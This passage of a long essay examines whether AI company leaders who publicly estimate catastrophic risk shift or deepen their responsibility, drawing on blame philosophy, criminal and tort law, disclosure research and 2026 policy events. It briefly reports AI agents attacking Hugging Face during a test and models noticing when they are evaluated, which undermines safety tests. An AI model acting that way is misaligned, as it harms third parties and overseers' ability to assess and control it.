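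Berislav Marušić takes up harder cases in *Evidence and Agency* (2015). People promise to stay married for life or to give up smoking, though they know that many who make such promises break them. Marušić argues that they can be sincere without ignoring the evidence. In his view, keeping the promise is up to them, so they may decide whether they will keep it by considering their reasons for doing so instead of the failure rate.

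A p(doom) from the head of a frontier company mixes the question of what will happen with the question of what he will decide to do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he puts the risk at 25 percent, of which 15 points come from other developers and 10 from his own company. He can only forecast the 15. The 10 depend partly on how his systems behave, which he also has to forecast, and partly on whether he releases them before he understands them, which he decides. When he announces 25 percent, his audience hears a single number about the world, which hides the part he could change immediately.

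The leaders can fairly reply that most of what they predict is outside their control, and that someone describing a whole industry can't mention himself in every sentence. Evidence about one's own likely behavior can also be useful. An alcoholic who knows his record is wise not to keep whisky in the house, even if he sincerely intends not to drink it. Amodei's remark in February that Anthropic was under enormous commercial pressure could likewise be a reason to restrict in advance what the company may do. A leader who predicts his own company's lapses acts responsibly if he takes precautions against them, but if he takes none, he is in the position of Sartre's gambler.

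### Calling the outcome inevitable

Amodei's January essay called the coming passage "inevitable", and Altman told Musk in 2015 that almost nothing could stop humanity from developing AI. If nobody can prevent an outcome, it seems pointless to ask any one person why he brought it about.

Karpf replied to Amodei's September essay that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable. He argues that money determines how new technologies develop, and that regulation changes where the money is. On this view, the present race seems inevitable only because a handful of companies face few rules and have many willing investors.

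Karpf's argument concerns what kind of AI gets built and how quickly. Calling AI "inevitable" can hide the difference between those questions and whether anybody ever builds it. Even if somebody will build very powerful AI this century, it doesn't follow that anyone has to build it by 2028 or with today's methods. Amodei himself now thinks that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the timing, which is not inevitable, may matter more than anything else.

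The claim that AI is inevitable, even if true, also excuses less than it seems to. If two arsonists, unknown to each other, set fire to opposite ends of a house, and either fire would have destroyed it, each is still to blame even though the house would have burned down without him. The leaders can reply that their case is different because they joined in order to put the fire out. This is the race rationale, and people can examine and dispute it because it gives the leaders' reasons for building AI. A leader who says only that AI is coming whatever anyone does gives no such reasons.

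In fairness to Amodei, he used the word "inevitable" in an essay urging people to act. He wrote that humanity's rite of passage with AI will test "who we are as a species", which implies that the outcome is still open. Altman's 2015 email comes closer to shifting responsibility, because he went straight from claiming that nobody could stop AI to proposing that he build it.

### Passing the decision to governments

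In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), employees of frontier companies asked the American government to support work on the tools needed to pace AI development deliberately, because competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone. The signers included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, who have more say over that pace than almost anyone in government.

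A company that calls for regulation and carries on as before can blame whatever follows on the legislators who didn't act. It will usually have a commercial reason to carry on. As 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out, each week a company holds back, a rival can win over customers, investors and researchers with a better model.

Asking for a law can also be the most responsible thing to do, because only a government can bind a company's rivals. A factory owner who asks for a law on smoke, and would have to obey it, hasn't passed his responsibility to anyone. He starts to do so when he blames the lack of a law for smoke he could have filtered himself. One of the statement's signatories, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, made much the same point in a comment published with it, saying he wanted the laboratories to start designing these mechanisms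 voluntarily, before the government got involved.

A company could launder its responsibility even after the law took effect, by saying that the regulator had approved its model. Rubel and colleagues discuss a court case that shows how to prevent this. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis after seeing his score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely offenders are to reoffend. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence because the judge had explained that other, independent factors supported it. It also ruled that judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The judge therefore had to give his own reasons. A company would be in the same position if it had to publish its own case for releasing a model, as well as getting the regulator's approval.

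### Treating notice as consent

Many risky activities are acceptable because the people at risk have been warned. A sign that says "Danger: blasting", for example, lets walkers take another path. But when AI company leaders warn of human extinction, the risk applies to everyone alive, and nobody can use the warning to avoid it.

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the idea that the industry needed better marketing. He said he had a duty to be transparent about the risks, and described the resulting public concern as "democratic accountability working as it should". But concern alone doesn't hold anyone to account, and voters horrified by the essay could not use it to remove Amodei or stop a training run. Two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, according to 80,000 Hours, so if warning people about a danger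 counted as asking their permission, the answer would be no.

Amodei doesn't claim that the public has consented. He wants public concern to lead to constructive solutions, and in September he wrote that society must have a say in how people use the technology. Warning people is also a first step towards consent, since they can't agree to a risk they have never heard of. The charge fits better when a leader offers his candour as a substitute for letting the people at risk decide.

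In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Landemore (2026) proposes getting such a decision from a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the laboratories and national governments. The assembly's members could at least say no, though their vote would not be the consent of eight billion people either.

Disclosure can also change how the person making it behaves. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Volunteers guessed how much money was in jars of coins seen only briefly and from a distance, and earned more for closer guesses. Each received a suggestion from an adviser who had been able to study the jar. The experimenters paid some advisers for accurate guesses and others for high ones, which gave the second group a reason to exaggerate. They told some of the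 volunteers advised by that group about this incentive.

Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those with an undisclosed conflict of interest suggested about $20, and those whose conflict was disclosed suggested about $24. The guessers discounted the advice, but not by enough. Their average guesses were about $14, $17 and $18, so those who had been warned guessed highest. The researchers offered two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate more because they expect listeners to discount their advice, or they may feel that misleading someone is acceptable once that person has been warned.

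Later experiments have given mixed results. The same three researchers found the effect again in 2011. Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters found in 2013 that disclosure neither hurt nor helped. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein reported in 2014 that advisers tended to avoid a conflict when they were free to do so and would otherwise have to disclose it. So disclosure seems to do the most harm when the adviser can't avoid the conflict and the listener has no other source of advice.

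The comparison with AI is loose because the advisers disclosed a bias in their advice, whereas the leaders disclose a danger in their product, and nobody has run the experiment on chief executives. It still raises the question of whether leaders feel free to take more risk after issuing a warning. Like the advisers in the 2014 experiment, the leaders could end their conflict of interest, in their case by giving up their shares or their jobs.

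### Earning credit by confessing

Von Neumann supposedly joked that some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin. A leader who admits a risk can also get credit for the confession itself. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, a commentary on one of Amodei's essays, saanyaojha rejects the usual suspicion that he is protecting his market position. She thinks he feels a real obligation to describe what is coming, and she admires his intellectual honesty.

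A leader who states the odds of extinction may well be honest, and honesty deserves credit. Hiding a danger is worse than announcing it, as the history of the tobacco companies shows. The problem arises if people who praise a leader for disclosing a risk also excuse the decision to take it. Admitting the risk does not reduce it, just as a driver who admits that his brakes are bad is no safer to ride with than one who hides it.

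Psychologists have studied whether people give themselves this kind of credit. In *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (2001), Benoît Monin and Dale Miller first gave some participants an easy chance to reject crudely sexist statements. All the participants then read about a job in a male-dominated industry and said whether it would suit a man or a woman better. Those who had rejected the sexist statements were more willing to say that it would suit a man. Psychologists call this effect moral licensing, in which a good deed, or even a good opinion, seems to make the next questionable act feel more permissible.

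The licensing effect has turned out to be smaller and less reliable than it first seemed. In 2014 Irene Blanken and her colleagues tried three times to reproduce another well-known licensing experiment and failed. The next year they combined 91 studies, with more than 7,000 participants, and found a fairly small average effect of about 0.31 standard deviations. But averages of published studies are usually too high, because journals prefer to publish positive results. When Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott corrected for this in 2019, one method gave about 0.18 and another roughly zero.

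The more recent meta-analysis *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (2025) is the most relevant to public confessions. Amanda Rotella and her colleagues combined 111 experiments and found a licensing effect of about 0.61 when other people observed the participants' good behaviour and about 0.14 when nobody did. They concluded that licensing has more to do with reputation than with self-image. People who have been seen to behave well may behave worse afterwards because they expect others to think well of them.

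A chief executive who admits the risk on television has a very large audience, so if licensing affects him at all, it should be in its stronger form. But most of these studies concern small choices made within minutes by people with little at stake, so they can't show that an interview in September makes him more willing to approve a training run in November. The studies are a better reason for his audience to be careful about how much credit they give him for the admission.

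### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics claim that warnings about extinction draw attention away from the harms AI is already causing. If they are right, a leader who gives such warnings could be held less responsible for those harms without ever mentioning them.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim that warnings of an AI catastrophe distract people from AI's immediate harms. Their 2025 paper, *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*, reports three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its present effects on society, or about its benefits, and then said how much various risks worried them. The headlines about catastrophe made people worry more about catastrophe but no less about immediate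 harms, which worried participants more than catastrophe did.

This is good evidence against the simple version of the charge, that one fear pushes out another in people's minds, but weaker evidence about institutions. A person can worry about two things at once more easily than a legislature can pass two bills, and the experiments didn't measure what newspapers print or committees discuss. The experiments also used headlines, and people may respond differently to a warning from the head of the company that made the product.

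### The June 2026 proposal

*Policy on the AI Exponential* is a good test of the charge that admitting a risk shifts responsibility for it, because it calls for government power over companies like Amodei's own. Until then, he wrote, Anthropic had mainly supported laws that required developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. It had helped pass such laws in California and New York. Now that the risks were "clearly here", he wanted oversight more like that of the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aeroplanes.

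Anthropic published a legislative proposal with the essay. Qualified third parties would have to test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. They would look for dangers from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. If a model presented unacceptable risks, the government could block its release or have it withdrawn. Amodei also wanted safeguards against officials using this power to favour their friends, and wanted companies to protect their models from theft and report incidents promptly.

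The essay meets the first two conditions for laundering, because Amodei is responsible for what Anthropic builds and is trying to give the government a say in what happens to it. The fourth and fifth conditions are hard to find, since a government that could block Anthropic's models would make the company more accountable for them than it is now. Amodei also refused to leave everything to the state, because he worried that AI would become too powerful for either governments or companies to control alone. He named the East India Company as an example of what companies can turn into.

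A critic can still object that he asked for a power to block releases, when a model can do damage before its release. About a month after he asked, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Tighter security rules might have helped, but a veto over releases would have come too late.

Anthropic offered a draft law and promised substantial financial backing for it, but the essay didn't commit the company to obeying outside testers before a law existed. Amodei also doesn't support every law on the subject. In a footnote, he says he had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks, because rigid requirements written too early can miss the risks that matter.

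### "We Must Pace the Frontier" and the answers to it

Three months later Amodei went further, offering a team of outside evaluators lasting access to Anthropic, similar to an employee's, regardless of what anyone else did. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. They would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess both its training process and its finished models. International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* quotes his promise of desks, badges, company laptops and permissions "mostly comparable to what internal risk assessment teams have".

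The rest of the plan depended on rival companies and governments, including the agreements on pace for which he wanted an antitrust waiver. He also called on governments to require the other frontier companies to match Anthropic's commitment.

Amodei titled the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, but the one step he took alone, bringing in evaluators, doesn't slow anything down. As he describes their role, evaluators can see that a company is going too fast but can't stop it. In June he had wanted the government to have the power to stop a company. He argues that inspection has to come first, because no company can trust a rival's promise to slow down unless somebody can check it. That is a good reason to begin with evaluators, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic couldn't also set itself a limit and have the evaluators confirm that it was keeping to it.

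The essay gives less support to the charge that Amodei blames others. He wrote that it would be a mistake to dismiss the Hugging Face attack as one company's failure, that similar but milder incidents had happened at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if the attack had been its own. Someone trying to shift responsibility would more likely have blamed OpenAI alone.

Altman answered the same day. He agreed about pacing, called the evaluators a great idea and promised, "we will do the same". The next day he added that OpenAI didn't think it had to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before giving people confidence in its safety, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. This removes an excuse that Amodei's plan might have given other companies, since they can't blame competition law for failing to do what they could do alone.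 But Altman was talking about safety work, and antitrust law may be a real obstacle to an agreement between rivals to limit their rate of progress.

Of the three rivals who responded to Dario Amodei's essay, only Altman promised to do anything. Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right," and International Business Times points out that Anthropic is a major customer for his data-centre capacity. According to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development*, Hassabis said that the essay pointed "towards the right path forward" but that the details still needed work, and he connected it with Google DeepMind's own proposal for an industry-wide standards body. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the full plan.

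### What the companies had carried out by December 2026

Anthropic began to keep its promise after 33 days. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its assessments. It said evaluators should be independent and should not, for instance, own shares in the company.

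Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing the redacted text. Other evaluators have less favorable terms. SecureBio, which is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish.

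Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic had since become more open in the negotiations, according to a person familiar with them.

OpenAI took 65 days, announcing a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. METR is examining alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire analyses models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish its findings.

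Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their own alignment or their developers' control. OpenAI has limited their access but has agreed that Apollo may publicly describe the limits.

The pilot offers less than Altman had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found it much more restrictive than the "employee level" access he had described. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of evaluators and was glad that OpenAI had acted without being forced, but concluded that the pilot didn't meet the September commitment.

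Outside evaluators could themselves help companies shift responsibility. The companies choose them, and a company whose model later causes harm could reply that independent experts had been given access. According to Reuters, AI companies are presenting outside evaluators as a way to develop the technology safely without slowing it down, although Amodei had proposed them as the first step towards slowing down. METR's right to dispute redactions and Apollo's right to describe its limits are the best protection against this, because a company can't as easily use an evaluation as an excuse when the evaluator can say what it wasn't allowed to see.

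OpenAI presented its pilot as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that companies signed in September, and Mowshowitz noticed that the company didn't mention Altman's pledge of 12 September. He took this as a sign that OpenAI might be retreating to the weaker of its two promises, though he hoped he was wrong and that the pilot would lead to more. If OpenAI has retreated, Altman still owes the people who heard his pledge an explanation, even though evaluators have now arrived.

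## Whether knowing the risk makes the blame greater

Outside evaluators work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, so either company will find it harder to claim after an accident that it didn't know what its models could do. The companies' leaders will find it even harder to plead ignorance, because they have described the danger in public for years. Some critics think this makes the leaders more to blame, arguing that a person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent and carries on is worse than one who never saw the danger.

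### Why ignorance can excuse

People usually blame someone for a harm only if he knew he might cause it, or should have known. Philosophers call this the knowledge condition on blame. A nurse who kills a patient by injecting him from a mislabeled bottle isn't to blame if she had no reason to doubt the label.

Ignorance doesn't always excuse people from blame. Aristotle remarked in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that lawmakers punish people who are responsible for their own ignorance, and double the penalty for drunken offenders. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith describes a doctor who damages a premature baby's eyes by giving it too much oxygen. He would have known the danger if he had kept up with his medical journals. He is plainly to blame for not reading them, but it is harder to settle whether he is also to blame for the baby's injury.

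Gideon Rosen sets a stricter condition in *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003). He argues that someone who acts in ignorance is to blame only if the ignorance is his fault, and that it is his fault only if he knowingly neglected to do something about it earlier. On this view, all blame goes back to a moment when the person did what he knew was wrong, and Rosen thinks we can rarely be sure there was one.

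A leader who states the odds of catastrophe knows about the danger, but he may sincerely believe that he is right to go on, and Rosen thinks a sincere moral mistake can excuse as well as a factual one. Elizabeth Harman disagrees, arguing in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* (2011) that people who know the relevant facts and do wrong can be to blame even if they are convinced they are doing right. If Harman is correct, a leader who misjudges how much danger he is entitled to impose on strangers is not excused by that mistake. He may still be excused if his mistake is about a fact, such as how his rivals would behave without him.

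### Negligence, recklessness and knowledge

The American Law Institute published the Model Penal Code in 1962 as a pattern for state criminal laws. Section 2.02 ranks offenders by their state of mind, and three of its levels matter here:

- A person is negligent if he should be aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and isn't, and a reasonable person would have taken far more care.
- A person is reckless if he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would act in his situation.
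- A person knowingly causes a result if he is aware that his conduct is "practically certain" to cause it.

Suppose three drivers each run a red light and hit a cyclist. The driver who was daydreaming and never noticed the light is negligent. The one who saw the light and hoped the road was clear is reckless. The one who saw the cyclist in front of him and kept driving acted knowingly.

Amodei's 25 percent is far from practical certainty, so he doesn't knowingly cause a catastrophe in this sense. He can't be merely negligent either, because negligence means failing to notice the risk. If he is guilty of anything on these definitions, it is recklessness. The Code has no offence of risking human extinction. The nearest is "risking catastrophe" in section 220.2, which makes it a misdemeanour to recklessly create a risk of catastrophe with fire, explosives or other dangerous means that the section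 lists.

### The aggravation argument

The case that the leaders' knowledge makes their conduct worse has three premises:

1. The leader believes that building frontier AI carries a substantial risk of catastrophe.
2. He goes on building it.
3. The risk is not justified.

It follows that he is reckless, and more to blame than someone who does the same thing without seeing the danger.

The leaders' own statements, if sincere, support the first premise, and nobody disputes the second. Almost all the disagreement is about whether the risk is justified. A surgeon who knows that an operation has a 25 percent chance of killing her patient isn't reckless to go ahead if the patient would otherwise die. Because the risk is justified, knowing about it doesn't make her blameworthy.

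The race rationale is an argument against the third premise. If a company's marginal risk is negative, its leader makes everyone slightly safer by building, even if the total risk is high. Critics who call a leader reckless because he puts the risk at 25 percent therefore leave out how his company changes that risk. The leaders leave it out too, since they haven't published estimates for their own companies. In a criminal trial, the prosecution would have to prove that the risk was unjustified, but outside court, someone who knows he is exposing others to danger owes them his reasons. A leader who states the risk has shown that he knows about it, and he still has to explain what entitles him to take it.

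American criminal law allows this kind of defence. Section 3.02 of the Model Penal Code lets a person break the law to avoid a greater evil. But he can't use that defence against a charge of recklessness if he was reckless in bringing about the situation or in judging that he had to act. Both limits are a problem for AI companies. Their founders helped to start the race they cite as a justification, and Jacob Coxon's complaint about excessive paranoia inside Anthropic, if it is fair, suggests that people there haven't judged the need to race very carefully.

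The benefits of AI also affect how much blame these leaders deserve. According to Cumhuriyet's *Anthropic'in CEO'su Amodei'den yapay zekanın gelişim hızına yönelik itiraf*, Amodei told CBS that the benefits outweigh the risks and that he believes AI will cure diseases people have suffered from for thousands of years. This is a reason to build AI at some point, but a weaker reason to release it on a particular date. A year's delay would postpone the cures rather than prevent them, although people would die in the meantime.

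Judge Learned Hand gave courts a rough way to weigh a precaution in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. A person should take a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is what the precaution costs, L is the loss it guards against, and P is how much it lowers the probability of that loss. Suppose, purely for illustration, that delaying a model by a month would cut the chance of extinction by one in a million. With 8.3 billion people alive, the delay would prevent 8,300 expected deaths. At $10 million a life, which is close to the values American regulators use, it would be worth $83 billion. Anthropic's revenue for the whole third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month, according to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The delay would be worth almost fifteen times everything the company earned that month.

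The calculation fails if the month lets a less careful rival take the lead and raises the risk by more than one in a million. So a leader who wants to justify the risk has to defend his beliefs about his rivals more than his beliefs about AI.

An AI company leader can't defend his conduct by pointing out that everyone else in the business does the same. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to pick up the weather forecast. Few tugs carried radios then, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owners liable, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up a useful device. This matters for AI because companies have largely set their own standards. When CBS News published *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* in November 2025, Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers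 to run safety tests.

The founders also cannot easily blame their shareholders. Mowshowitz reports that a single special share gives Anthropic's founders 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters. Musk can elect a majority of the board that oversees xAI, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*.

In September 2026 Amodei moved away from giving one figure. He told Anderson Cooper on CNN that a fixed percentage makes the danger sound like "a roll of the dice", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*. He said the chance of disaster is very low if people take the right paths and could be higher than the quoted odds if they take the wrong one. This is compatible with his old estimate of 25 percent. If the risk were 1 percent on the right path and 49 percent on the wrong one (both figures invented), 25 percent overall would mean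 he thought the two paths equally likely.

His new answer is more accurate, and it also makes him easier to blame. Nobody is at fault for an outcome decided by chance, but if the outcome depends on how companies build AI, then every shortcut is somebody's decision, and he makes many of those decisions at Anthropic.

### What the statement adds to the belief

Suppose two chief executives both privately believe that the risk of human extinction is 25 percent. They run identical companies and take identical precautions, but one gives the figure on television and the other has never been asked. If building is reckless, they are equally reckless. Knowing about the danger makes the conduct worse, and the interview only proves that the first executive knew.

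Stating the odds of extinction does not add to a leader's blame, though critics often confuse stating the risk with knowing it. If speaking added to the blame, a leader could reduce it by keeping quiet, which is absurd.

A public estimate is useful evidence because its date shows that the leader knew of the risk by then. But the evidence is imperfect, because a leader who exaggerates the odds for effect looks guiltier than he is.

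Stating the risk publicly can sometimes make it better or worse to build the AI. A warning that attracts investors helps pay for the AI, so if the marketing hypothesis is right, the speaker has added to the danger by mentioning it. A warning can also help by giving legislators and the public time to respond. Which effect is larger depends on what the audience does.

### Four leaders in the same business

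Suppose the leaders of four companies build the same dangerous system. The warner tells the public it might kill everyone. The concealer believes the same but says it is safe. The avoider suspects a serious danger and makes sure he never finds out. The denier sincerely thinks there is no danger.

A leader who conceals the risk of extinction is worse than one who states it. Both take the same risk with the same knowledge, but the one who conceals it also deceives people, and so takes away their chance to protect themselves or stop him.

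Lawyers call it wilful blindness when someone deliberately avoids confirming what he suspects. The usual example is a courier who suspects a suitcase contains drugs and doesn't look inside. Courts often treat such a person as though he knew. In *Criminally Ignorant* (2019), the legal philosopher Alexander Sarch argues that this is fair only when the failure to find out was bad enough to make up for the missing knowledge. Someone who stays ignorant so that he can deny everything later may be as culpable as someone who knew, but someone who merely put off an unpleasant inquiry may not be.

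In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that to be wilfully blind, a person must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The company in that case had copied a rival's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check whether its design infringed any patents, but did not tell him it was a copy.

An AI company is an avoider if it skips a test because it fears the result, but not if it runs tests that don't work. For example, Anthropic told investors that its models may notice when they are being evaluated, which puts "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", as Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. But a company that releases a model knowing its tests are unreliable is taking a risk it is aware of, so it is in the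 same position as the warner.

A leader who sincerely denies the risk can still be to blame, though he seems the least blameworthy. Under the Model Penal Code he can't even be wilfully blind, because the Code exempts anyone who actually believes that the fact doesn't exist. W. K. Clifford's *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) explains why sincere belief isn't always an excuse. In his example, a shipowner is about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. He has doubts about its safety, but he reminds himself how many storms it has survived, and by the time it sails he sincerely believes it is safe. The ship sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford held him guilty of the deaths because he had no right to that belief on the evidence he had, and added that he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

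A denier who has studied the evidence and sincerely thinks the danger is imaginary is in a very different position from one who believes this because it is profitable. Jensen Huang, who puts the risk at zero, could be either. His confidence doesn't settle the question, since Clifford's shipowner was confident too.

| Leader | Believes the risk is serious | Deceives the public | Charge if the risk is unjustified |
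|---|---|---|---|
| Warner | Yes | No | Recklessness |
| Concealer | Yes | Yes | Recklessness and deception |
| Avoider | Suspects it | Often, by leaving things out | Recklessness, sometimes as bad as knowledge |
| Denier | No | No | Negligence at most |

A leader who warns of extinction may be more to blame than one who denies the risk, yet less dangerous. The denier takes no precautions, because he sees nothing to guard against, and a public that trusts him won't demand any. Many people would rather live near the warner's laboratory than the denier's, even if they blamed the warner more.

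### Tobacco and Exxon

On *60 Minutes* in November 2025, Amodei explained that he talks so much about what could go wrong because AI companies that don't could end up like the cigarette and opioid companies, which knew about dangers but didn't talk about them or prevent them.

The fullest account of what the cigarette companies knew comes from *United States v. Philip Morris*, which the government brought in 1999 under a law Congress wrote to fight organised crime. In August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled, in an opinion of more than 1,600 pages, that the companies had spent about fifty years deceiving the public about the diseases smoking causes, the addictiveness of nicotine and the supposed safety of "light" cigarettes. In 1954 they had promised in newspaper advertisements nationwide to put people's health above every other business consideration. In 1963 the general counsel of Brown &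 Williamson, one of the companies, wrote privately that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. In a 1995 interview, its former chief scientist, Jeffrey Wigand, described what it had covered up about addiction (PBS, *Mike Wallace reflects on the 60 Minutes tobacco story controversy*).

Exxon's own scientists gave the company numerical projections of global warming. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), by Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes, compared the projections they reported between 1977 and 2003 with what happened, and found that between 63 and 83 percent were accurate. On average they predicted 0.20 degrees Celsius of warming per decade, give or take 0.04. The paper also scored each projection on a scale where 100 percent is a perfect match and zero is no better than assuming that the climate won't change.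 Exxon's averaged 72 percent, while those that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 percent. Yet in 1997 Exxon's chief executive, Lee Raymond, told an audience in Beijing that the earth was cooler than it had been twenty years earlier. ExxonMobil has denied misleading the public.

The tobacco and oil industries both hid what they knew, and they knew more about the harm their products caused than AI leaders know about the harm theirs might cause. Doctors could count the deaths from smoking, and scientists could check Exxon's projections against measured temperatures. Nobody can check a 25 percent chance of catastrophe in the same way. An AI company's closest equivalent to Exxon's projections is its internal test results, such as how often a model tries to get around its safeguards. A company that hid those results would also be concealing what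 it knew, even if its chief executive talked about extinction every week.

In 1999 Philip Morris acknowledged on its website the overwhelming medical consensus that smoking causes lung cancer, and it went on selling cigarettes. Admitting this was better than lying about it, as the company had done before, but few people would say it made the business innocent. And people can't opt out of the risk from frontier AI the way they could refuse to smoke.

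### "The industry lied"

Amodei returned to the subject on 13 September 2026, the day after he published his essay on slowing down. Infobae's *Durante demasiado tiempo la industria le mintió a la gente* (2026) reports that Jo Ling Kent of CBS asked him for a message to frightened people who use Claude or ChatGPT at home. "I won't lie to you – there are real dangers," he replied, and said that "for too long the industry lied to people" about whether the technology had risks. He said that much of the industry had tried to make AI look as positive as possible, but that Anthropic never had. Infobae calls this the first time the head of a frontier laboratory had used the word "lied" about his own industry.

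Lying means saying something you believe to be false, so Amodei was accusing other companies of hiding a danger they knew about, and presenting Anthropic as a company that warned of it. He didn't name the companies, and the charge fits his best-known rivals poorly. Musk had been warning about AI since 2014, and Altman and Hassabis had signed the same sentence about extinction as Amodei. The charge may fit companies that dismissed the risk, or the cheerful advertising of companies whose leaders acknowledged it.

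The rest of the interview shows what he thinks follows from telling the truth. Asked whether Anthropic would stop releasing more advanced models, he said, "It doesn't mean that." He meant that the company must test each generation properly before releasing it. Kent also asked how much personal responsibility he felt. He said it had "always been very strange" for a private company to build this technology, and he agreed with people who ask why governments don't. "I'm uncomfortable," he said. He told her he would give up the technology "to the right combination of governments", but quickly reduced this to "some kind of oversight, some kind of joint governance" (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). When Kent said people feel that a few companies do whatever they want, he replied that he knew, that he had never wanted it, and that they had to find a way to change it.

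These answers clear him of concealment but not of recklessness. In his own comparison, he criticised the cigarette companies for failing to prevent the harm as well as for keeping quiet about it, so by his standard a company has to do more than disclose the risk.

Anthropic's CEO might reply that he warned the people with the power to stop him and they told him to carry on. Cooperativa's *CEO de Anthropic* (2026) reports that on the Sunday of his warning, Donald Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson said development must continue so that China doesn't take the lead. That spreads the blame to the politicians, but neither man ordered Anthropic to build anything, and neither can accept a risk on behalf of people in other countries.

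### Conscious disregard in civil law

Knowing about a danger can increase the damages a defendant has to pay in a civil case. Section 3294 of the California Civil Code allows punitive damages, which punish the defendant and come on top of compensation, if there is clear and convincing evidence of "oppression, fraud, or malice". Malice includes despicable conduct "with a willful and conscious disregard of the rights or safety of others", and fraud includes deliberately concealing an important fact. A leader who hides a danger could therefore be liable for fraud, and one who warns of it could still be liable for malice. A company owes punitive damages for an employee's conduct only if an officer, director or managing agent was personally at fault, or knew of the conduct and approved it. A chief executive's description of the danger on television would be some evidence that an officer knew about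 it.

*Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981) illustrates the rule. In 1972 a Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and another car hit it from behind. The Pinto caught fire, killing the driver and badly burning her passenger, thirteen-year-old Richard Grimshaw. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable, and managers had gone ahead without repairs that would have cost a few dollars a car. A jury awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million. The appeal court upheld the smaller award.

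Ford knew of a danger from one fuel tank in one kind of collision. A p(doom), an estimate of the odds of an AI catastrophe such as human extinction, is much vaguer, so it would be weaker evidence in most lawsuits. If an AI agent shut down a hospital's computers and a patient died, the family would gain little by quoting a chief executive on extinction, which is a different event. A company document admitting that its agents might break into other people's systems would help them more.

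### Lawsuits that quote the leaders

*Musk v. OpenAI* brought many of the founders' early fears into court, but Musk used them to support a claim that Altman had abandoned a charitable mission. In his federal complaint of August 2024, Musk accused Altman of preying on his concern about AI's existential dangers to win his support. A court can decide whether Altman did this without deciding how dangerous AI is.

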